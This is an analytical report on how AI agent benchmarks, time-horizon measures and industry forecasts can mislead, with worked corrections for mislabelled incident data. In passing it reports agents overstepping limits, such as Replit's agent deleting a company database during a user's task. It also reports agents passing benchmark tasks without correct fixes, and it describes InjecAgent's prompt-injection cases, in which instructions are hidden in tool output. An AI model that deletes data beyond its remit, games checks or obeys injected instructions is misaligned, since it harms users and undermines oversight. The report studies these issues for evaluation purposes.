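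Small scoring errors can still change a ranking. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, without fixing them correctly. These errors made 24% of the top 50 places on its leaderboard wrong, probably because the leading agents had very similar scores.

Zhu and colleagues report repairing only one test, CVE-Bench, which wasn't among the ten they audited. In CVE-Bench, agents try to break into vulnerable websites. One check counted an attack as successful if a particular command appeared in the database log, even if the database had never run it. Fixing this and another flaw reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points. The paper describes no repairs to the ten audited tests, so anyone who uses an old score needs to know which version of the test produced it. According to Epoch AI's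 page on SWE-bench Verified (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

### Sixteen hours of whose time?

METR's time horizon is probably the most influential measure of what agents can do, and also one of the most misunderstood. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization calculates it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed (using a geometric mean, which limits the effect of very slow attempts). An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. In simplified form,

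chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

An agent's time horizon depends heavily on the stated success rate. With an illustrative b of 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons but not the 99% horizon. Estimating that would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

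Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* (2026) describes METR's aim as measuring "how long AI systems could work on their own". METR explicitly rejects this interpretation of the time horizon, which is based on how long a person would need to do the task. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon might run for only a few hours. A long run also does not imply a long horizon, since METR treats a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

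Agents in METR's tests work without human help, so a long time horizon is good evidence that an agent can finish a difficult, well-specified task alone. It isn't evidence that people let agents do so, and the median turn in Claude Code lasted only about 45 seconds.

The latest values are also hard to state precisely. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. In May 2026 METR added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long. METR (2026) had expanded the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. The best models' horizons may be well above 16 hours.

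Longer tests haven't fully solved the problem. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR then added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In the update's full title, METR also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

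### The trend is firmer than the number

In late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the results depend on the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so a 16-hour horizon could become anything from 7 to 37 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

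As with a constant undercount of incidents, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate, but one that changes with task length would. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but says that this could change the doubling time. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting another uneven error, a modelling mistake. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, but had a smaller effect on older models.

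Equal multiples of a time horizon also may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model whose horizon rose through the lower range may have improved less than the chart suggests. Current models are well past that range, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

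### One model, two scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. Both figures come from ARC Prize, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

A set-up can determine what a model sees at each turn, what it remembers and how it chooses an action. Changing the set-up can therefore raise a score by 30 points without any change to the model, and can also reverse a ranking. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up. That is almost nine points more than OpenAI's Astra scored on the same set-up, but a headline that compares Fable's 79% with the 100% Astra scored on a different set-up puts OpenAI far ahead.

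Astra's standard score is better for comparing models, while its adapted score is closer to what a skilled team can achieve by building software around a particular model. Someone who buys a finished agent gets the model and the software together, so the standard score may underestimate the product.

The set-up can't explain most of the recent progress. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, two models scored more than 70% without special adaptation. This is a large improvement at learning unfamiliar games, but even a perfect score wouldn't be evidence of general intelligence, although the test's name refers to it.

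### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most scores are averages, and an average can hide how often a system fails on work it usually gets right. Kelly and colleagues tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) with 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had previously answered incorrectly. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. When answers had to be consistently correct across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the average for those five models fell to 86%.

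Measured this way, the failure rate rises from 2–4% to 14%. A person who reads every answer may barely notice the difference, but it matters a lot for an agent that works unattended. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time and never notices its mistakes would complete a 20-step job without error only 54% of the time. Real agents should do better, because they can often catch and fix their mistakes. But 73% of the wrong answers in the exam came from visual perception, and an agent that misreads a button on a web page may not realize its mistake.

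METR's results have a similar pattern. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt on about a third of the tasks, failed in every attempt on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its average was near 50%, but a user would need to know which tasks it completed every time to safely leave it alone with them.

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Their exam consists of questions rather than tasks done with tools, so its 86% isn't an estimate of agents' reliability. But the method would work for agents too, and a test that repeats each task with small changes would be more relevant to unsupervised use than an average of single attempts.

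### A thousand attacks and no accidents

A reliable score can still mislead people if the test covers only a small part of what its name suggests. Kumar and colleagues, who compiled the Agent Incident Registry, compared its records with the 1,054 cases in InjecAgent. Each case combines one of 62 attacks with one of 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use. The attacker always hides an instruction in the text that the tool returns.

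The registry divides incidents among 12 "surfaces", such as browser agents, coding agents and memory stores. By Kumar and colleagues' reckoning, InjecAgent covers three:

| Kind of agent | Matching tools | Cases (tools × 62 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 3 | 186 |
| Browser agents | 7 | 434 |
| Enterprise assistants | 7 | 434 |
| The other nine surfaces | 0 | 0 |

The benchmark's thousand cases come from pairing items on two much shorter lists, so they are less comprehensive than their number suggests. The number of cases for each kind of agent depends only on how many of the 17 tools resemble those it uses, and doesn't reflect how often attackers target it.

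The more serious gap is that every InjecAgent case involves an attacker. The registry contains 92 safety failures without an attacker, 87 of which caused realized harm. An agent could resist all 1,054 attacks and still delete a company's database while working on a user's task, as Replit's did. Other well-known tests have the same gap. AgentDojo checks what an agent has changed across 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, but all the security cases involve attacks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent refuses harmful requests from its user.

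InjecAgent's developers aren't to blame for this, since the "Injec" in the name refers to the one kind of attack they set out to test. The mistake is to use the score as evidence that an agent is safe in general. Kumar and colleagues' comparison also has limits, since they decided which tools matched which surfaces and their employer sells security products for agents. They also warn that the number of records in the registry shouldn't determine what benchmarks test first. But anyone can confirm that InjecAgent doesn't test for accidents. Doing so would require different cases, such as misleading file names, excessive permissions or a backup that fails halfway through a job.

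### Do better scores mean better work?

Benchmark developers could reasonably reply that a name is only shorthand. Nobody expects a title to list the tools, scoring rule and success rate, and specialists know to look them up. They could add that a flawed test can still measure progress if its tasks and scoring stay the same.

Some evidence from a more realistic setting supports this. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, or about 1.8 times as fast. METR assigned the models at random, so the difference is unlikely to be due to Fable 5 having better users.

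However, that task had an objective measure of success, as most benchmarks do and much real work does not. In observations dated September 23, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results can be checked, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, which requires judgment, its staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

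Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tried current models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, one of which, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

OpenAI's figures from its own research vary by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, the process of running a trained model. A single average would hide this difference, which matters to anyone deciding which tasks to give the agents.

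These figures are also relevant to one of OpenAI's own labels. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which OpenAI defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, and "under human direction" allows plenty of help. An agent can therefore meet it while failing more than half of its afternoon-length tasks when working alone. A reader who pictures a human intern would probably expect something more reliable.

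In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam criticizes benchmark horizons by comparing them with in-house data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, he puts the benchmark horizon on September 1 at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's in-house estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply in-house horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

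Those ratios exaggerate the gap because they compare the best model available anywhere with the models each company was using. When Naam corrects for this, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. His benchmark horizons are also extrapolations from Epoch AI's index rather than METR measurements. The two kinds of task differ in ways that have little to do with an agent's ability. METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's own researchers already know the code and would finish the same job sooner. Some in-house tasks may also be impossible as described. If more than a fifth of even the shortest ones were impossible, no model could reach an 80% success rate on them.

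Still, these problems would have to be very large to eliminate a 33-fold gap. Shifting the horizon by the factor of 2.3 from ErnestScribbler's analysis would leave a gap of about 14-fold. Naam also finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. So a rising score is evidence that agents are improving, but a doubling of the benchmark horizon probably doesn't double the length of the jobs a company can hand over.

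METR's pilot suggests a way to measure how much less human help a newer model needs, which a benchmark score can't show. Researchers could randomly assign staff an older or a newer model, give both groups the same real project, and have experts grade the results without knowing which model produced them. The researchers would also need to record every correction and approval.

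## Forecasts that rest on labelled data, and how to correct them

Labels can affect a forecast in two ways. A forecaster may extrapolate from past data sorted by label, and the rule for deciding whether the forecast came true may also depend on a label. People often overlook the rule because nobody has to apply it until the deadline.

### The projects that Gartner expects to fail

In June 2025 Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Gartner doesn't explain how it arrived at this figure or at the estimate of 130 genuine vendors in the same press release. Its webinar poll concerns investment rather than cancellations.

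Gartner doesn't define "project" or "canceled", so it is unclear whether ending a two-week trial, pausing work for a year or merging an agent into another product would count. It is also unclear which projects the denominator includes. Including those that start in late 2027 would lower the share canceled, because they have only weeks to be canceled, compared with at least two and a half years for projects that began before June 2025.

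The forecast could come true whether few or most real agent projects are cancelled, if the "agentic" label also covers other projects. Gartner says that many uses "positioned as agentic" don't need an agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies run 1,000 projects labelled "agentic" and only 300 involve real agents. If they cancel 75 of the 300 and 350 of the other 700, the overall share is 42.5% and the forecast is correct, but only 25% of the real agent projects were cancelled. If they instead cancel 210 from each group, the overall share is almost the same, at 42%, but 70% of the real agent projects were cancelled.

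Publications still repeat Gartner's forecast that 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled by the end of 2027. DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026), a Japanese report on a Gartner talk in August, has it in the headline. AlgeriaTech wrote that it was "playing out largely as predicted" by mid-2026. Supporting that claim would require a count of cancelled agent projects. Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects over unclear goals, but that figure covers AI of every kind and counts firms instead of projects. If every firm ran ten projects and half the firms dropped one each, only 5% of projects would have been cancelled.

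In August 2025, Gartner forecast that 40% of enterprise applications would have task-specific agents by the end of 2026. In the same release, it expected the vast majority to have AI assistants by the end of 2025. If they did, vendors could reach 40% by renaming about half of those assistants "agents", without writing any new software.

### A lawsuit in an agent's name

In early 2026, traders on the betting site Polymarket could bet on whether an AI agent from Moltbook would sue a human by February 28. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that launched in late January. Struct's *Moltbook AI agent sues a human by Feb 28* gives the full rules and lists 1,372 traders and $663,000 in trading volume.

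The outcome depended mainly on how a court filing described the plaintiff. "Yes" would win if the filing identified the plaintiff as an AI agent associated with Moltbook and made legal claims against a person. It would win even if a human filed the case on the agent's behalf, the court didn't recognize the agent as a legal person, and a judge dismissed the case immediately. The rules excluded a human posing as a bot, but they didn't require the AI to have decided to sue.

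Yellow's *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?* reported a price of nearly 45 cents for Yes, implying a chance of about 45%, and read it as a sign of "broader unease" about Moltbook. The traders may have felt no unease, since anyone willing to pay a filing fee could try to bring about a Yes outcome. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* (2026) dismissed an apparent lawsuit as a stunt and noted that people give these agents their personas, sometimes to shock readers. The last trades Struct lists priced Yes at 99.9 cents, although it shows no official outcome. If the rules had required the agent to choose to sue and to file the suit with its own tools, the price would probably have been far lower.

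Undefined words cause the same trouble outside AI. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* describes a market with more than $47.3 million in trades on who would "perform" at the Super Bowl. The rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics during the halftime show but had no microphone, and the traders had no agreed way to tell whether that counted as performing.

A forecasting question can also depend on how more than one party uses a label. Metaculus' *When will it be reported (in mainstream media) that Open AI thinks* (2024) asks when the press will report that OpenAI believes it has reached "level 3", its stage for agents that reliably carry out tasks over several days. OpenAI has to apply the label, and then a journalist has to report it. A model that worked reliably for a week would not resolve the question if OpenAI called it something else.

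### The same 25% for two kinds of breach

In late 2024, Gartner predicted that by 2028 companies would trace 25% of enterprise breaches back to "AI agent abuse" by outsiders or malicious insiders, according to Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back* (2024). In June 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 25% of breaches would come through "agent-based attack surfaces" because of badly managed machine identities and weak controls.

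Gartner's 2024 and 2026 wordings describe different categories of breach. A criminal who uses an agent to break into an ordinary database arguably fits the 2024 wording but not the 2026 one. The percentage and the deadline stayed the same while the category changed, which suggests that Gartner didn't calculate the figure from counts of either kind of breach. The percentage of breaches that qualify in 2028 could differ greatly between the two wordings, and investigators may be unable to apply the older one because attackers have most of the evidence about their own tools.

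Forecasts of a single event are even more vulnerable to false labels. Forrester, another research firm, predicted that an agentic AI deployment would cause a publicly disclosed data breach in 2026 and lead to dismissals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester*. Suppose the press covers 200 breaches that involve no agent, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly blamed on one. The chance of at least one false "agentic breach" is then 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Requiring dismissals as well makes a false confirmation less likely, but it doesn't establish whether the software was an agent.

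Another Gartner forecast depends less on the word "agent". Gartner (2026) expects 25% of enterprise generative AI applications to have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. It expects agents to drive the increase, but an application counts whether or not anyone calls it an agent. "Minor" still needs a definition. The OECD's monitor also lists the forecast itself as an entry, *Gartner Warns of Rising Security Incidents in Generative AI Applications by 2028* (2026), so a forecaster who uses the monitor's totals could extrapolate from an earlier prediction.

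### Forecasts that need no label

Some forecasts don't depend on whether vendors call their products "agents", because they are based on how models perform on fixed tasks. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, one set of questions for 2026 includes whether METR's time horizon at 50% success will exceed various numbers of hours. Metaculus asked what the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index would be on August 31, 2026, and 109 people gave forecasts.

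Removing the label from a forecast doesn't remove its other errors. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gave an 85% probability that an AI system would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. Given the flaws that OpenAI found in that test, neither outcome would be clear evidence of what the system can do. Such forecasts are also about capability, so they can't replace forecasts of incidents or of how much freedom companies give their software.

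A question about autonomy can specify what people contribute. For example, *Hurtling through 2026*, a forum post of predictions, asks whether AI can make a long, high-quality text adventure from a one-paragraph prompt. Some games already on sale are advertised as made almost entirely by AI, but the writer bets that most took more human work than writing one paragraph. The writer decides by personal taste whether a game is good enough, but the advertising doesn't affect the result.

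Manifold's *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run* defines autonomy even more carefully. The agent must choose at least one important training setting itself, and it must be able to change settings without prior human review and resume after a pause without approval. A person may still approve the whole project at the start. However, the question resolves on the company's own statement that the agent worked "autonomously", or similar wording. Companies may use such words loosely to impress investors, or publish nothing because they fear regulation. The title also sets the threshold at $1 million, while the detailed criteria set it at $10 million, so the market's 31% may combine answers to two different questions.

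### Writing the question without the word

The table compares a poor question about data breaches with an improved draft. The minimum of three actions follows the AI Agent Index's requirement of three tool calls.

| Part of the question | Poor version | Version without the label |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent causes a major data breach in 2027 | In 2027, software exposes personal data on at least 10,000 people to someone with no right to see them |
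| What the software did | Not specified | A language model chose the action that exposed the data, as at least the third action since the last human instruction |
| What people did | Not specified | Nobody approved that action before it took effect |
| Evidence | Credible media reports | A court filing, regulator's report, published log or technical account by the company that establishes each fact |
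| Missing evidence | The person who settles the question decides | The event doesn't count |

With the second version, a company can't affect the answer by calling its software an assistant, but many real cases will not count. For example, nobody has published the approval setting in the PocketOS deletion, so that incident would not count under a similar question about deleted data. A low price could therefore mean that forecasters expect few breaches of this kind, or that they expect companies to keep their logs private.

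A platform could help separate these explanations by also asking forecasters what share of large breaches will have a public account of who approved the harmful action. It could also run the poor and strict versions of the original question side by side. The gap between their prices would show how much forecasters think the label and the missing evidence matter together.

### An incident rate with invented numbers

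The figures in this example are invented, except for the two error rates for incidents, which match those implied by Wang and colleagues' check of two databases. A catalog contains 400 incidents labelled "agent", and a market report counts 1,000,000 deployments with the same label. The apparent rate is 4 incidents per 10,000 deployments.

The label's precision for incidents is 0.73, so 292 of the 400 are genuine. Its sensitivity is 0.75, so the true total is 292 ÷ 0.75, or about 389. This is close to the original 400 because the false positives and the missed incidents nearly cancel. A check of the deployments then shows that only a quarter of those labelled as agents are real agents, and that there are no real agents without the label. That leaves 250,000 agents, so the corrected rate is 389 ÷ 250,000, or about 16 incidents per 10,000 agents.

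Inflated deployment counts therefore made real agents look about four times safer than they were. The general formula is

true rate = labelled rate × (incident precision ÷ incident sensitivity) ÷ (deployment precision ÷ deployment sensitivity)

and the bias can go either way.

| Invented case | True incidents | Real agents | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels taken at face value | 400 | 1,000,000 | 4.0 |
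| Main example | 389 | 250,000 | 15.6 |
| As above, but the label finds only a quarter of real agents | 389 | 1,000,000 | 3.9 |
| 90% of labelled deployments are agents, but half of all agents have no label | 389 | 1,800,000 | 2.2 |
| Main example, but only 20% of labelled incidents are genuine and none are missing | 80 | 250,000 | 3.2 |

With 389 true incidents, the bias reverses once there are more than about 973,000 real agents. That could happen if many agents work inside ordinary software under other names. The bias also reverses if reporters blame agents for so many unrelated failures that the incident count is more inflated than the deployment count, as in the last row.

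The main example's two error rates for incidents come from a broad definition of "agent" that includes many chatbots. Only 242 of Wang and colleagues' 950 candidates, or about 25%, were high-autonomy incidents. If the 250,000 deployments are agents in a strict sense, the incident count should use the same definition. That would leave about 102 of the 400, and a rate of 4.1 per 10,000 deployments if the label missed none, or 5.4 if it missed a quarter. Using the same definition for both counts removes most of the fourfold correction.

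The correction matters most when a forecaster combines data from different sources. If there are 1,000,000 real agents next year, the labelled rate predicts 400 incidents, while the main example's corrected rate predicts about 1,560. But the labelled rate can still be used to predict next year's labelled incidents from next year's labelled deployments, provided the error rates stay the same.

### Correcting a trend

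A forecaster should begin by defining the property to be forecast in terms that another person can check, such as "software that changed a live system without a person approving the change" rather than "autonomous agent". The forecaster should then use the same definition for every year, and for both incidents and deployments.

The next step is to check random samples of labelled and unlabelled items against the original sources, much as Wang and colleagues did. Reading only the headlines isn't enough. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a headline that blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, although the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

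The samples should also represent the items being counted. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* recommends drawing the validation sample with the same random design as the main sample, because errors may be more common among prominent or risky items. An analyst who checks only famous incidents could get error rates that don't apply to the rest.

Unlabelled items are harder to check because agents may be rare among them. If an analyst checks 300 unlabelled deployments and finds no agents, the true share could still be as high as 1%. In a market with 20 million unlabelled deployments, that would mean 200,000 hidden agents, and the rate in the main example would fall from 16 to about 9 per 10,000. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for harm to pregnant women in police crash reports, corrects only within the reports that an initial search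 picked out, 78% of which were true cases, because false positives would outnumber true cases across all reports. An analyst could likewise search first for software that has permission to act, though the corrected count would still leave out any agents the search missed.

The corrected figure needs an interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model found some evidence of mental ill health in 29.4% of 2,977 British police logs. Correcting this against human reviews lowered the figure to 22.9%, with a 95% interval of 19.4% to 26.7%. The raw figure is outside the interval, so the correction made a real difference. In the invented example, suppose the estimate that a quarter of deployments are agents came from checking 200 deployments. Its interval would be about 19% to 31%, and that uncertainty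 alone would put the incident rate between 13 and 20 per 10,000.

An interval of this kind assumes that the error rates in the checked sample also hold for the data being corrected. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) shows that a correction may achieve little when that assumption is doubtful. An automatic scorer measured a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two test conditions. Correction with error rates from a separate audit reduced the difference to 3.2 points, while a language model that rated every item found a difference of 7.0 points. If the language model was right, the raw figure was 4.3 points too high and the corrected figure was 3.8 points too low.

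When the definition changes, someone has to recode the old records. Wang and colleagues recoded their working set of 200 incidents after each revision of their categories. For a database with thousands of records, an analyst can recode a random sample from each past year, estimate that year's error rates, and use them to correct its totals. This would help with AI Incident Database records that predate its rule for tagging agents.

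Some data can't be recoded, such as survey answers to a question that no longer exists. Poleg's *Firms using AI* plots the data from before and after the Census Bureau's November 2025 change of wording as two separate series, with a visible break between them. An analyst can join two series if both rules have been applied to the same period. If the old rule gives 120 incidents for a year and the new rule gives 80, multiplying earlier totals by two-thirds puts them on roughly the new scale. This works only if the ratio was stable, and the Census change affected some industries much more than others, so a visible break is often safer.

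If nobody has measured the error rates, the forecaster should report bounds. In the invented example, suppose that incident precision is between 0.6 and 0.85, incident sensitivity between 0.6 and 0.9, deployment precision between 0.15 and 0.4, and deployment sensitivity between 0.6 and 1. The rate is then between 4 and 38 per 10,000. The raw rate of 4 is at the bottom of this range, so the labels almost certainly make agents look too safe. Bounds can also show that a comparison is unreliable. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* allows for an error of five percentage points in each condition, and only one of its three measured differences is certain to keep its sign.

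Even with correct labels, incident reports don't measure risk on their own. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, built a model that also adjusts for reporting delays, deployment and media attention. They tried it on self-driving cars, for which California's mandatory reports record crashes and miles driven. The AI Incident Database had only 75 self-driving incidents over 128 months, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. Deepfakes have no equivalent of mileage, so they used the popularity of open-source tools among programmers, which is a rough guide to how many people make deepfakes.

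Abraham and colleagues conclude that their model and others like it are inadequate for determining risk. They propose that experts use the models' output to place each type of incident in one of six phases, such as "rare", "rapidly expanding" or "endemic". Current agent data may not support anything more precise. But people can also give expert judgments too much authority. In an informal post, the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

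### The costs of correction, and the risk of overdoing it

Hand-coding 200 labelled and 300 unlabelled records for each of five years comes to 2,500 records. At an assumed 20 minutes each, that takes more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Many forecasters won't do this to estimate one probability, so it makes more sense for the database's managers to do it once and publish the results.

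Language models can do some of the labelling, but they are weakest at judging what the agent decided, which matters most for measuring autonomy. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, two models from different companies labelled each incident independently. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.88 on the adversary but only 0.65 on what the agent had decided, and a third model settled 134 incidents on which they disagreed. It would be sensible to let models label the easy cases and have people check the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.

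Correcting for label errors is sometimes not worth the effort. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* favors monitoring error rates over correcting every estimate when the false-positive rate is much lower than the measured share of items with the label. If 40% of products are labelled as agents and only 1% of non-agents get the label by mistake, false labels barely affect the total. A forecaster would still need to know how many real agents the label misses.

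Strict definitions also go out of date. A requirement of three tool calls may separate agents from chatbots in 2025 but include nearly every chatbot by 2028. Strict definitions can also miss what people care about. The Manifold question *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* implies a 76% chance that the first system to meet Metaculus's detailed criteria for general AI will fall short of what the question's creator would call AGI, though very few people have bet on it. The best protection is to record the facts behind each classification, so that later analysts can apply a new definition to old records without rereading every source.

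The most serious objection to correcting for false labels is that over-correction can hide a real rise in harm. Suppose the share of incidents labelled "agent" rises from 7% one year to 10% the next, sensitivity is 90%, and an analyst assumes a specificity of 90%. At that specificity, false labels alone would produce a 10% share, so the corrected share is below zero in the first year and exactly zero in the second. An analyst who replaces the negative figure with zero would report no agent incidents in either year. If specificity was really 95%, the true share rose from 2.4% to 5.9%.

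Small samples can also produce a corrected estimate of zero, even when the error rates are right. In simulations for *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023), this happened in some small samples because they contained so few cases, although 10% of the population had the disease. A forecaster can reduce the risk of misleading readers by publishing the raw share, the assumed error rates and the corrected figure before any negative value is set to zero. In the example above, readers would then see that the raw share had risen by almost half, and could work out that a specificity only slightly above 90% would imply a real increase.
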